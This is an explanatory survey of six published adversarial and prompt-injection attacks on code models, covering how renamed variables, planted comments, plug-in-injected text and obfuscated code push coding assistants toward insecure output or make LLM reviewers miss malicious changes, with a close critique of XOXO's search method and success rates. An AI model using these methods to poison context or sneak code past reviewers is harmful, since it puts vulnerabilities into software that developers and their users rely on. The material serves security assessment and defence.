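# Attacks on code models through the code they read: XOXO, ShadowCode, INSEC, ITGen, Flashboom and CoTDeceptor, and how each is detected

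## What code models read, and what counts as a trigger or a backdoor

A code model is a machine-learning model that completes, writes, classifies or reviews program code. The best-known ones power coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. Others rate how likely a function is to contain a bug, or comment on a change before a team merges it. All of them take text as input, and some of that text usually comes from people the user has never met.

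Six published attacks exploit this: XOXO, ShadowCode, INSEC, ITGen, Flashboom and CoTDeceptor. In each, the attacker changes code or comments that reach the model, and the model then writes insecure code or gives a wrong verdict on code. Anyone who runs a coding assistant or an automated reviewer needs to know which of the six could reach it and which checks would catch them. Much of the answer depends on what job the model does and whose text ends up in its input.

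### Three jobs for a code model

In *A Survey on Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) counted, across 947 studies, 112 programming tasks on which researchers had tried language models. The six attacks concern only three of those tasks.

One task for code models is completing or writing code. The model receives an unfinished file, sometimes with a request in plain English, and returns new code. If an attack succeeds, insecure code enters the user's project under the user's name. XOXO, ShadowCode and INSEC target this task.

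Code models also classify code, which is the task ITGen attacks. A classifier returns a label from a fixed set. Two standard tests are defect detection (whether a function contains a bug) and clone detection (whether two fragments do the same thing). Classifiers often return a probability along with the label. An attacker can use this probability by checking it after each edit and keeping the edits that lower it.

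The third is reviewing, which Flashboom and CoTDeceptor target. Someone asks a large language model in plain language to find vulnerabilities or malicious logic in code, and it answers the same way. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides code tasks into understanding and generation. Reviewing involves both, because the model judges code as a classifier does but generates its verdict as text. When the reviewer fails, existing vulnerable or malicious code goes undetected.

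### One completion request, from the editor to the model and back

Suppose a developer at an online shop is working in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. She types the name of a function that should look up orders by customer, then pauses for a suggestion. VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) describes what the Copilot extension does next. To avoid a new request, it first checks whether she is typing what the last suggestion already contained, whether a stored suggestion fits, or whether a request from her previous keystroke is still running. If none of these applies, it gathers material from the current file, the other open files and the wider workspace, and formats it into a prompt.

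A model's context is everything it receives with a request, and that context has grown. Copilot once used only the file on screen. GitHub (2023) described "neighboring tabs", a technique that drew on every file open in the editor, and was by then experimenting with algorithms that would consider the whole codebase. The developer in the example opened some files, but the extension selected the material sent to the model.

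Ryan Salva, GitHub's vice-president of product, describes the remaining steps in *How GitHub Copilot handles data*. The prompt goes to a proxy, a server between the editor and the model, which checks it for toxic language, relevance to programming and attempts to trick the model into revealing how it works. The prompt then goes to the model, and the answer returns through the same proxy, which checks it for obvious bugs and common vulnerabilities such as SQL injection, where text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The proxy also removes email addresses and hard-coded passwords, and it truncates or discards answers that fail its checks. In the editor, the extension tidies the indentation and syntax, chooses whether to show one line or several, and displays the result as dimmed text, which the developer accepts by pressing Tab.

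Salva's account is undated and mentions only OpenAI models, whereas the current VS Code documentation explains how to switch to another model, so details of the pipeline may have changed since. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) surveyed seven assistants: Copilot, Cody, Codeium, Continue, Cursor, Replit and Tabnine. All seven automatically add context from the current file. All except Continue also add code from other files in the project, and Copilot and Cody draw on other projects too. The assistants then pass the model a single string that doesn't mark who wrote each part, whether the developer, a colleague or the author of a third-party package.

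Štorek and colleagues also found that none of the seven assistants let a developer view, limit or log what it had gathered. This does not fully agree with Salva, who describes a setting that keeps chosen content out of Copilot's completions. But an exclusion list is of limited use against an attacker, because whoever fills it in has to know beforehand which files to distrust. It also does not show them what went into any particular prompt.

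Language models usually pick each next word-piece, or token, with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. In the same survey, Štorek and colleagues tried to recover this setting by intercepting the network traffic between assistant and model. Where they succeeded, it was between 0 and 0.2, which is close to no randomness. This helps the attacker, because an edit that misleads the assistant once will probably do so again if the rest of the context stays the same.

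Code models are meant to respond to context in this way, and VS Code's documentation advises programmers to use descriptive names and comments for that reason. It also warns that suggestions can repeat mistakes in the surrounding code, which can happen without an attacker.

### Backdoor, adversarial example, indirect prompt injection

People use these three terms loosely, but each calls for different checks. The terms differ in whether anyone has tampered with the model and, if nobody has, whether the planted text carries an instruction.

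| | Has anyone tampered with the model? | Does the planted text carry an instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Yes | Makes no difference |
| Indirect prompt injection | No | Yes |
| Adversarial example | No | No |

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker builds into a model by tampering with its training data or its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) describes two phases. During training, the attacker adds a small number of samples that pair a chosen pattern, called the trigger, with a malicious answer. In use, the model behaves normally on ordinary input but gives the malicious answer whenever the trigger appears. Chen and colleagues list variable names, snippets of code and words in comments as typical triggers.

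An adversarial example is an input altered to make an untampered model give a wrong answer. The alteration is usually slight, and in code it usually leaves the program's behavior unchanged, as when an attacker renames a variable. An indirect prompt injection also works on an untampered model, but the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read while working for someone else.

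A code model computes *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* is the input and *θ* is the model's weights. A backdoor attacker replaces *θ* with *θ′*, chosen so that *f*(*x*; *θ′*) looks normal for ordinary *x* but goes wrong when *x* contains the trigger. In the other two cases, *θ* stays as the developer left it. The attacker adds a perturbation *p* to the input, and the harmful output is *f*(*x* + *p*; *θ*).

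A short comment in a source file can lead a code model to choose a weak cipher in three ways. If an attacker has trained the model to choose the weak cipher whenever it reads that comment, the comment is the trigger of a backdoor and does nothing to any other model. If the comment contains a readable English instruction to use the weak cipher, and an ordinary model complies, it is an indirect prompt injection. If the comment contains no instruction, but the attacker found by trial that it makes an ordinary model more likely to choose the weak cipher, it is an adversarial example.

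All six attacks act on untampered models at the time of use, so none of them is a backdoor. They are still often listed alongside backdoors, partly because reviews of the field cover both. Chen and colleagues, for example, sorted 56 papers on attacking code models into 16 on backdoors and 40 on adversarial attacks. Many people also now use "trigger" for any piece of input that sets off unwanted behaviour, whether or not anyone trained the model to respond to it. This wider sense is more convenient, as long as nobody infers a backdoor from it. The edits can also look identical. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* covers true backdoors whose triggers are meaning-preserving changes, so an investigator who finds a suspicious renaming cannot tell from it which kind of attack she has found.

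This distinction determines where defenders should look for an attack. According to Chen and colleagues, defences against backdoors often search the training data for outliers, remove them and retrain the model on the rest. This deals with poisoned training data but does not protect against the six attacks, which do not require poisoned data.

The line between an instruction and a disturbance is less clear. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has separate entries for backdoor poisoning, indirect prompt injection and evasion, the usual name for attacks with adversarial examples. XOXO fits under evasion, since its edits are renamings and contain no commands. ShadowCode is harder to classify. In *TPIA*, named after the attack's earlier name, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2024) call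 it a prompt injection and describe the planted comments as containing malicious instructions. Yet an automatic search picks tokens for those comments by their effect on the model's output, which is how adversarial examples are built. Yang and colleagues distinguish their attack from earlier adversarial attacks on code generation by its purpose. The earlier attacks mostly made the output worse, while theirs aims to produce one chosen piece of malicious code in one chosen place. Either label is defensible, but a filter that looks for readable commands may find none.

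### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and compute its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. Of the 40 papers on adversarial attacks in the review by Chen and colleagues, 33 used black-box access and 7 used white-box.

Some black-box interfaces give an attacker more information than others. When Štorek and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI's interface to GPT 4.1 returned the probability of each token the model produced, while Anthropic's interface to Claude returned only the text. An attacker can use those probabilities to tell how close a failed attempt came to working.

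Keeping a model's weights secret gives only limited protection, because an attacker can develop an attack on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and then try it on the closed one. An attack that works on both is said to transfer. Yang and colleagues assume this kind of attacker.

### Success rates, and two common checks

Papers on these attacks report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, but this definition alone isn't enough to interpret the figure.

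Imagine a tester who gives a model 200 programming tasks. Before any attack, the model writes secure code for 120 of them and insecure code for the other 80. The tester then plants the altered context and runs all 200 again, and 60 of the 120 secure answers turn insecure. One paper might divide 60 by the 120 answers that the attack could have spoiled, and report 50%. Another might divide the same 60 by all 200 tasks and report 30%. The run is the same, the model is the same, and only the denominator has changed. (A careless third paper might count every insecure answer after the attack. If the original 80 stayed insecure, that makes 140 out of 200, or 70%, and credits the attack with faults that the model committed unaided.)

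Štorek and colleagues calculate the attack success rate (ASR) only over outputs that were correct before the attack. On their security benchmark, the models passed 36% to 52% of the tasks before the attack, so an ASR of 50% would mean that the attack spoiled 18% to 26% of all tasks. This method is reasonable, since an attack can't break code that already fails. But a reader who wants to know how often the attack would give a user worse code needs the share of all tasks.

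The number of tries matters as much. Suppose one altered input has a 5% chance of success, and the attacker can try 20 different ones on each task and succeeds if any of them works. If the tries are independent, the success rate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. That rate applies to an attacker who can rehearse on a private copy of the victim's set-up, while one who gets a single attempt to plant a comment has a 5% chance.

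Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of ASRs fail on such points. Their main example is jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules, but they think the argument applies broadly. They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each rate must measure its own quantity accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a medical example, in which a higher two-year survival rate on a new drug does not show that it is better than an old drug with a lower three-year rate. Meeting the second condition often depends on who or what decides that an attack has worked, because a suite of security tests and a language model acting as judge can give different verdicts on the same code. So a reader cannot rank the six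 attacks by their headline rates, which come from different tasks and different definitions of success.

Perplexity is one of two checks that recur in the evidence on detection. It measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and is calculated as the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. If a model gave every token a one-in-ten chance, the text's perplexity would be 10. Filters flag text whose perplexity is above a set limit, so they are better suited to catching gibberish in a comment than a variable with a new but ordinary name.

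Static analysis checks code for faults by applying rules, without running the code. For example, a rule might flag every database query that a program builds from raw user input. Static analysis can check model-written code as easily as human-written code, but Štorek and colleagues point out that scans of whole repositories often raise too many false alarms, and that the tools have difficulty detecting logical flaws that can't be found without a precise specification of the application.

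## Finding out which attacks a deployment is exposed to

Success rates can't rank the six attacks, but a team can still work out which of them could reach its own tools. Five questions do the sorting:

1. What job does the model do?
2. Who can write text that reaches it?
3. Is the altered text code or a comment?
4. Can the attacker make do with querying the model or a similar one, or must the weights be readable?
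5. Does one trigger serve every request, or does the attacker search for a new one each time?

Asking the questions in this order saves work because a team can answer those about the job and the writers from its own records, and those answers rule out nearly every attack that can be ruled out. The other three questions, about the attacker, seldom rule out an attack, but their answers affect which checks could detect it and how many developers a single planted edit can harm.

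| Attack | Job of the model | Who writes the altered text | Code or comment | Access the attacker needs | One trigger or a new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOXO | Completing or writing code | A contributor with commit rights | Code: names only | Queries | New search for each target |
| ShadowCode | Completing or writing code | The author of a package, or of public code that people copy or tools retrieve | Comment | Weights of an open model; the result carries over to closed products | One comment for each chosen place and piece of bad code |
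| INSEC | Completing code | A plug-in maker, or anyone else who can alter requests | Comment | Queries | One fixed comment in every request |
| ITGen | Mainly classifying code | Whoever supplies the code to classify | Code: names only | Queries, with scores in the answer when the model classifies | New search for each input |
| Flashboom | Reviewing code | Anyone who can add code to what the reviewer reads | Code: added snippets | Probably a readable open model; the result carries over to others | A tool selects snippets and fits them to the code |
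| CoTDeceptor | Reviewing code | Anyone who can submit a change | Code: a disguised malicious part | Queries to similar public models | New search for each malicious part |

### The model's job

A team that runs only a completion assistant can rule out Flashboom and CoTDeceptor as threats to its own tools, and a team that runs only a reviewer can rule out XOXO, ShadowCode and INSEC.

It's safer to count the jobs a firm's code assistants do than the products it has bought, because one assistant may do two of the three jobs. Most people know GitHub Copilot as a completion tool, but *Make a Feint to the East While Attacking in the West* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Flashboom, attacks it as a code auditor.

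ITGen fits its row least well. In *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models*, Huang, Sun and Yan (2025) tested it on nine models that covered both classification and generation. Generation in this research can mean summarising code in English. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare ITGen with their own attack. They count a summary as spoiled if it shares no four-word sequence with a reference summary, a threshold they take from earlier work that includes ITGen. A bad summary is a nuisance, but it doesn't add a vulnerability to a program. On this evidence, a team with only a completion assistant has little to fear from ITGen itself.

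Štorek and colleagues also ran the search behind XOXO against classifiers that detect defects and code clones, and it worked on them too. For a team that runs a classifier, the ITGen row therefore represents any attack that searches for misleading names.

### Who can write text that reaches the model

This question usually takes the longest to answer, because the writers include people who have no account in the project.

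XOXO assumes the attacker has an account that can commit to the project. In the scenario Štorek and colleagues describe, a malicious contributor studies which parts of the project an assistant uses as context, guesses from the issue tracker what a colleague will build next, and commits a renamed identifier before the colleague starts. Everyone else then receives the new name through version control. Large organisations tend to settle on a few assistants for licensing reasons, so the attacker can set up the same one privately and test the attack first.

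Developers can widen the context themselves. Cursor and Continue let a user add a folder or a whole codebase, and chat assistants can carry material over from earlier sessions. Continue automatically reads only the current file, but it can also read a colleague's edits to other files once someone adds the rest of the project.

ShadowCode requires no account. Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes code containing a planted comment. A developer may copy the code or install it as part of a package, or a tool may retrieve it from public sources and add it to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Installing a package exposes the model to the comment only if the assistant includes the file that contains it. A team therefore needs to know whether its assistant reads installed packages, and whether developers open package files in the editor or paste from them.

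INSEC would not show up in the commit history or the list of dependencies. Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, assume that the attacker controls what the editor sends to the model. They built a VS Code plug-in that alters the Copilot extension, and they mention other openings, such as intercepting requests or offering a malicious wrapper around a commercial model. This assumes a lot of access, and an attacker with such a plug-in can also run commands with the user's own privileges, which may do more harm than insecure suggestions. The assumption is still plausible, since Jenko and colleagues point to malicious plug-ins that users had downloaded millions of times.

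An LLM reviewer reads code from whoever submits it, and on an open-source project that can be anyone. In *CoTDeceptor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker submits malicious code through the ordinary contribution process of an upstream project, one that other projects build on. If the reviewer there passes the code, everyone downstream receives it with the next update. CoTDeceptor can therefore harm a firm that has no LLM reviewer if one of its suppliers uses one, and a table of the firm's own tools would not show this exposure.

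### Code or comment

XOXO changes only names, and the harm appears in what the assistant later writes for another developer rather than in the renamed code itself. ITGen also changes names, but its only effect is that the model mislabels the function containing the new names.

ShadowCode and INSEC both add a comment. ShadowCode's is in a file, where anyone who opens it can read the comment. INSEC adds its comment only to the request, on the line above the point of completion, so it never appears in the developer's own copy of the file.

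The two attacks on reviewers, Flashboom and CoTDeceptor, both work through code. Flashboom leaves the vulnerable code unchanged and adds other snippets that draw the model's focus away from it. CoTDeceptor obfuscates the malicious code, disguising it while preserving what it does. A comment can steer a model that has yet to write the code, but a reviewer can check the comment against the finished code, which may be why neither attack depends on one.

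This question matters most when somebody proposes to strip comments from everything the assistant reads. That would remove ShadowCode's comment but make suggestions somewhat worse. It would not stop the four attacks that alter code, and it would stop INSEC only if the comments were stripped after the plug-in had added its own.

### Access and reuse

Keeping a model's weights secret does not protect a deployment from any of the six attacks. Jenko and colleagues built INSEC without access to the weights, the token probabilities or even the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. XOXO benefits from token probabilities but can work without them. A CoTDeceptor attacker practises on public models that resemble the model reviewing the code, and never sees how the defender has configured the actual reviewer.

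ShadowCode is the clearest case of an attack that needs readable weights. Yang and colleagues take them from an open model, ideally the one that underlies the product, and otherwise whichever open model gives the best results. Flashboom probably needs an open model too, because it exploits attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs some parts of its input more heavily than others, and closed services don't normally expose that. But Li and colleagues report that Flashboom carries over between models, so a closed model used to review code isn't much safer.

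A classifier's exposure can depend on how much of its output an attacker sees. Duan and colleagues assume an attacker who sees a confidence score for each class, which they describe as consistent with ITGen and similar attacks. A service that returns only a label doesn't reveal the scores that guide these attacks. They also say that their goal is controlled testing on benchmarks, where the tester knows the right answers, and not a demonstration against a live service. An attacker targeting a live service may have less information than the tester.

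How often an attacker must search for a working attack helps indicate the likely victim. INSEC inserts one precomputed comment into every request, whether or not the request has anything to do with security. Each comment normally targets a single type of weakness, though Jenko and colleagues found that several comments can be joined. A ShadowCode comment is made for one place in the code and the bad code to insert there, such as a call that sets up encryption and a weak mode for it. Once published, the comment can affect any developer whose project includes it and who reaches that place.

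XOXO requires much more work per victim than ShadowCode or INSEC. In security tests by Štorek and colleagues, attacks averaged between roughly 2,900 and 5,900 queries, depending on the model and the search method. The researchers don't claim that a renaming found in one context will work in every other. XOXO therefore suits an attacker with a particular project in mind more than one who wants to reach many victims, for whom ShadowCode and INSEC are a better fit.

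The same difference affects clean-up. A firm that finds one INSEC comment can search for the identical string in requests from every other machine, but finding one XOXO renaming gives it almost nothing to search for, because the next one will use a different ordinary name.

### A firm with an assistant and a reviewer

Suppose a firm sells booking software to hotels. Its developers use a completion assistant that gathers context from across the project, and they install whatever plug-ins they like. The software depends on about two hundred public packages, and the firm keeps its own patched copies of a few of them in its repository. Forty employees and a changing group of contractors have commit rights, and outsiders can propose changes to the open-source parts. A large language model reviews every incoming change and writes its findings in prose. Both this model and the completion assistant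 are closed commercial services.

The firm's models complete and review code, and nothing it runs sorts functions into fixed classes, so ITGen does not apply. The reviewer resembles a classifier in that it decides whether a change is safe, but there is some evidence that ITGen would not work against it. The CoTDeceptor paper (Li et al.) states that ITGen is ineffective against detectors that reason step by step, though this is weak evidence because the paper promotes a rival method. The firm's reviewer also gives outsiders no score to use in an attack.

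The question about writers rules out none of the other five attacks. Any contractor could attempt XOXO. ShadowCode could enter through the patched packages, because their files are now inside the project, where the assistant looks for context. If the firm had kept all its packages outside the repository, exposure to ShadowCode would depend on whether the assistant reads them there and whether developers open or copy them. INSEC remains possible because developers choose their own plug-ins. Flashboom and CoTDeceptor remain possible because strangers can submit code to the reviewer, and CoTDeceptor could also arrive already approved, inside one of the two hundred packages.

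Asking whether the altered text is code or a comment doesn't rule out any more attacks, but it does show that the reviewer may catch less than the firm expected. Suppose a contractor submits an XOXO renaming. The reviewer checks the change for vulnerabilities and finds none, because the renamed code is harmless. There is no vulnerability to find until weeks later, when an employee accepts an insecure suggestion and submits it in good faith. ShadowCode's comment may never reach the reviewer if the firm doesn't send package updates through review.

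Using closed models doesn't reduce the number of attacks the firm is exposed to. Contractors use the same assistant every day and can experiment with it, and attackers can prepare planted comments and disguised code on other models.

The attacks differ in how widely each could be reused against the firm. A malicious plug-in could affect every request from every developer who installed it. A planted comment in a patched package could reach anyone working on the relevant feature. XOXO would require a contractor who knew what a colleague was about to write, which the firm's contractors might learn from its issue tracker.

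That leaves the firm exposed to five of the six attacks, though changes to its setup would alter this. If it allowed only plug-ins it had inspected and sent requests straight to the vendor, the only remaining risk from INSEC would be a malicious update to an inspected plug-in. Closing the repository to outside proposals would mean that Flashboom and CoTDeceptor could come only from insiders and upstream projects. If the firm later bought a scanner that gave each submitted function a risk score, and let contributors see the score, it would also be exposed to ITGen.

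## Testing an assistant against renamed variables in shared code: XOXO

XOXO is short for cross-origin context poisoning. A contractor at the hotel-software firm who tried this attack would rename variables in shared code, changing only the part of a colleague's prompt that he is allowed to edit. Renaming variables doesn't change how the program runs, so its tests would still pass.

Štorek and colleagues, who presented XOXO at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, report an average success rate of 73.20% against eight models. That figure mostly covers ordinary bugs. The rate for security holes is lower and is probably based on about a dozen programming tasks per model.

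### What the attacker has to know

Štorek and colleagues cite recent supply-chain attacks to justify assuming a malicious insider, and few security teams would dispute that assumption. Their assumption that the attacker can reproduce the victim's context is harder to accept. The attacker needs to do so because a renaming that works in one context may fail in another.

The XOXO survey of seven assistants shows how an attacker could approximate an assistant's setup. Intercepted traffic revealed the prompt templates and the model in use, but it revealed the temperature for only three products (Copilot, Continue and Cody). All seven also let the user change the underlying model, so an attacker may test the attack on a different model from the one the victim uses. Vendors revise these products often, so a team that wants to know its exposure should capture its own assistant's traffic instead of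 relying on the survey.

The attacker also needs a way to tell whether a renaming has worked. The experiments used the benchmarks' tests for this. If a colleague has not yet written the targeted feature, the attacker has to guess it closely enough to write tests for it, or read through thousands of suggestions by hand.

### One renamed variable in Copilot

Štorek and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a web application built with Django, a Python framework. The victim had to add a search over questions stored in the database. Django projects follow a standard layout, so the attacker could predict which file the victim would be working in, and Copilot took context from that whole file. The attacker renamed one variable there, a setting related to database queries.

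Before the change, Copilot suggested code that relied on Django to sanitise user input. Afterwards it suggested code that put the user's search text into a database command unsanitised, which opens the application to SQL injection. The result was the same over several sessions, and also when the variable was in another file that the victim's file imported. The filter that GitHub launched in February 2023 to block insecure suggestions did not block the vulnerable code.

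This attack worked on Copilot versions 1.239 to 1.243. The researchers reported it to GitHub and say, based on their own later experiments, that GitHub has since fixed it. Those experiments cover only this specific attack and would have had the same result if GitHub had merely changed the model behind Copilot, so they don't show that Copilot is protected against renaming in general.

The demonstration shows that XOXO can happen in a real product, but it covered only one application, one feature and one name, so it can't show how often. The new name was also somewhat related to the fault, because it might well have given someone reading the file a different idea of the project's habits than the old name did. In the benchmark experiments, the search took new names from a large public collection of Python code, so they had no such link.

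### How the search works

Suppose a function in the context contains four names, and the attacker has 1,000 candidate replacements for each. That makes 4,000 single renamings and about six million ways to change two names at once, which is far too many to try. Štorek and colleagues picture the possibilities as a tree. The original code is the root, each step along a branch adds one renaming, and a reverse step undoes it. (Mathematicians know this tree as the Cayley graph of a free group, hence the algorithm's name, Greedy Cayley Graph Search, or GCGS.)

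To choose a branch, the search watches how sure the model is of its answer. If the context is *c* and the model answers with the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the confidence score is

α(*c*) = (1/*n*) Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *c*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

This is the average log-probability per token. Dividing by *n* keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the total log-probability is about −1.05 for a 10-token answer and −10.5 for a 100-token answer, but the average is about −0.105 for both. The score is the negative logarithm of the answer's perplexity, so GCGS in effect looks for contexts in which the model assigns a low probability per token to its own answer.

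Earlier studies had found that models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, and GCGS uses this to guide its search. It first tries single renamings and records the model's confidence after each. If one of them makes the model answer wrongly, the search stops. Otherwise it combines renamings, starting with those that lowered confidence most, until a combination produces a wrong answer or the query budget runs out.

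Combining only pays if the effects add up. The researchers took pairs of renamings, *g*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ, that each lowered confidence alone, and tested whether the two together lowered it further than either did:

α(*g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ(*c*)) ≤ min(α(*g*ᵢ(*c*)), α(*g*ⱼ(*c*)))

On average they did, with p-values below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ across two sets of coding problems and the open models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Such small p-values don't mean that every pair behaves this way or that the extra drop is large, and the benefit to the attacker was modest.

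### Eight models and three benchmarks

Two of the benchmarks, HumanEval+ (164 problems) and MBPP+ (378 problems), consist of short Python exercises with tests. An attack on them succeeds if the model solved the problem before the attack and its new answer fails at least one test. CWEval-Python is the Python part of a security benchmark that Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *CWEval*. Each task has functional tests and security tests, which run the code to check whether it behaves insecurely. Here an attack succeeds only if the new answer passes every functional test and fails a security test.

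Štorek and colleagues gave each model the target problem and, as context, three solved problems picked at random from the same benchmark. They set the temperature to 0. Six of the eight models were open, and on these they ran both the full GCGS and an unguided version that only tries single renamings. They ran only GCGS on GPT 4.1, to save money, and only the unguided version on Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, because its interface doesn't return token probabilities.

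The XOXO paper calls this set-up conservative because three unrelated functions should influence a model less than the larger, more relevant context a real assistant gathers. But the prompt also asked the model to follow the naming and style of those functions and to reuse them where possible. That gives names more weight than a plain completion request would, so it isn't clear whether the set-up understates or overstates the attack's effect overall.

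| Model | HumanEval+, ASR in % (unguided / GCGS) | MBPP+, ASR in % (unguided / GCGS) | CWEval-Python, ASR in % (unguided / GCGS) | CWEval-Python tasks passed before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 92.0 / – | 98.4 / – | 40.0 / – | 40% |
| GPT 4.1 | – / 81.8 | – / 40.7 | – / 50.0 | 48% |
| Codestral 22B | 74.2 / 78.7 | 99.0 / 99.4 | 60.3 / 62.6 | 48% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 88.4 / 90.7 | 99.6 / 99.9 | 64.4 / 66.7 | 36% |
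| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 76.9 / 85.7 | 95.3 / 96.4 | 66.7 / 64.0 | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7 / 97.1 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 48.9 / 54.0 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 70.8 / 76.0 | 81.3 / 84.5 | 48.3 / 55.0 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 43.5 / 50.6 | 73.2 / 75.4 | 23.1 / 27.7 | 52% |

Inducing bugs took few queries, averaging 20 to 501 per attack. Attacks on GPT 4.1 succeeded half as often on MBPP+ as on HumanEval+, while every other model was more vulnerable on MBPP+. The researchers have no explanation for this difference.

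On 48.72% of the HumanEval+ problems, at least one of the eight models wrote faulty code that still passed more than 90% of the tests. The researchers reasonably point out that a reviewer could miss such small faults. In their own example, though, Claude wrote a function for differentiating polynomials that returned a list containing a zero when given a constant. The benchmark marks this as wrong, but the derivative of a constant is zero, so the bug looks more like a disagreement about how to write the answer. A high bug rate on these benchmarks therefore doesn't always mean that the model wrote harmful code.

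### Where 73.20% comes from

The headline figure is the mean of three benchmark averages. The two bug benchmarks together average 83.67%, CWEval-Python averages 52.26%, and

(83.67 + 83.67 + 52.26) / 3 = 73.20

So bugs account for two thirds of the weight. Averaging all fourteen results in each column of the table reproduces the averages exactly, but counts every open model twice and the two closed models once. This double counting makes little difference, since counting each model once, using its GCGS result where there is one, gives 84.2% for bugs and 52.5% for vulnerabilities.

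For security decisions, the relevant figure is the 52.26% rather than the 73.20%, but it appears to rest on few tasks. Peng and colleagues built 119 tasks across five programming languages. Before the attack, the models scored 36%, 40%, 48% and 52% on the Python part. These are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that part has 25 tasks. The success rate covers only tasks a model got right before the attack, which would leave between 9 and 13 eligible tasks per model.

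Most of the published rates fit this reading. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, for instance, would have had 13 eligible tasks. Five runs of each make 65 attempts, and 18 successes would give its rate of 27.69%. The "up to 66.67%" in the abstract would mean about six tasks out of nine for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B. GPT 4.1's 50% would be six out of twelve, and Claude's 40% would be four out of ten.

If the tasks were a random sample of security-relevant work, six out of twelve would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 79%. Repeated runs on the open models reduce the noise from the search, but they don't add tasks. Renaming did produce working, insecure code in every model tested, with 17 different CWE types across the eight models, but these results aren't enough to rank the models or predict how often the attack would succeed in a particular codebase.

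### Attack or ordinary fragility?

Averaged over the six open models, GCGS beat unguided renaming by about 5 percentage points on HumanEval+, 1 on MBPP+ and 3 on CWEval-Python. It did slightly worse for DeepSeek Coder 33B on CWEval-Python, which Štorek and colleagues attribute to the size of the dataset. Claude failed on 92% of the HumanEval+ problems it had previously solved, and 98% of the MBPP+ ones, when the search only swapped one name at a time. If random names work nearly as well as chosen ones, XOXO may mostly show that code models are fragile.

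In XOXO's tests on HumanEval+, attacks on Claude took 145 queries on average and succeeded on 92% of tasks, so roughly one query in 160 produced a bug. Most teams rename variables often, so they will trigger some of these bugs by accident.

Vulnerabilities are much rarer. On CWEval-Python, the same unguided search averaged 4,690 queries for a 40% success rate, or about one vulnerability per 11,700 queries. For GPT 4.1 with GCGS, the rate is about one per 8,300. An honest developer is unlikely to choose such a name by accident, but an attacker who can automate the search needs only time and money to find one. Sending thousands of nearly identical prompts is unusual for a developer and might expose the attacker, but the victim's firm would have no record of them if the attacker ran the search on a private account.

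The experiment lacks a control that sends the unchanged prompt as many times as the search sends altered ones. At temperature 0, the omission matters little for the open models but somewhat more for Claude, because Anthropic doesn't guarantee identical answers even at that setting.

The control matters a great deal for a side experiment at temperature 1, in which the success rate against Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B rose from 50.63% to 99.56% on HumanEval+ and from 27.69% to 82.54% on CWEval-Python. Štorek and colleagues conclude that higher temperatures make models more susceptible, and that their main results are a lower bound. But repeated tries also inflate this rate. A model that gets a problem wrong on 5% of its random draws without any attack has about a 97% chance of at least one wrong answer in 70 draws, the average number of queries in the HumanEval+ test. A renaming that succeeds only by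 chance doesn't make the model more likely to fail, so the victim will probably still get a correct answer.

### Newer models

The Claude version in these experiments dates from October 2024 and GPT 4.1 from April 2025, so both are old. In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to repeating the experiments on 2026 models. They studied coding agents, which read, edit and test files with little supervision. They took files from popular Python projects, cut out lines that scanners had flagged as risky, and let an agent fill the gaps. They kept only the files where none of ten completions had produced the weakness in question, then changed names in the code and counted how often the weakness appeared.

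With a mid-sized Qwen 3.5 model, random names produced the weakness in 11.8% of completions, averaged over six agents. Neutral names produced it in 6.6%, names from the researchers' own rival attack in 31.1%, and XOXO's names in 2.1%.

The 2.1% is hard to interpret because it is odd for a search to do worse than random names. Chang and colleagues count every completion, whereas Štorek and colleagues count a task as broken if any of many attempts succeeds. Chang and colleagues also had an interest in their own attack doing better, and they list XOXO's result without a coding agent, while their attack ran through six. The figure is therefore weak evidence that XOXO has become less effective, but no published result supports expecting a rate near 52% on a current assistant.

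The random-name result has the same gap as XOXO's experiments. A file that yields the weakness 10% of the time will still produce ten clean completions in a row about 35% of the time, so some of the 11.8% may be insecure code that the model would have written without any renaming. Chang and colleagues report zero for unaltered files because of how they chose the files. The difference between 31.1% with chosen names and 11.8% with random ones is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that well-chosen names can steer newer models too. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Within one agent, their attack succeeded in 5.0% of completions with GPT-5.4-mini and 75.0% with Gemma 4 31B. The ten models they tried include small ones from OpenAI and Anthropic but neither company's flagship.

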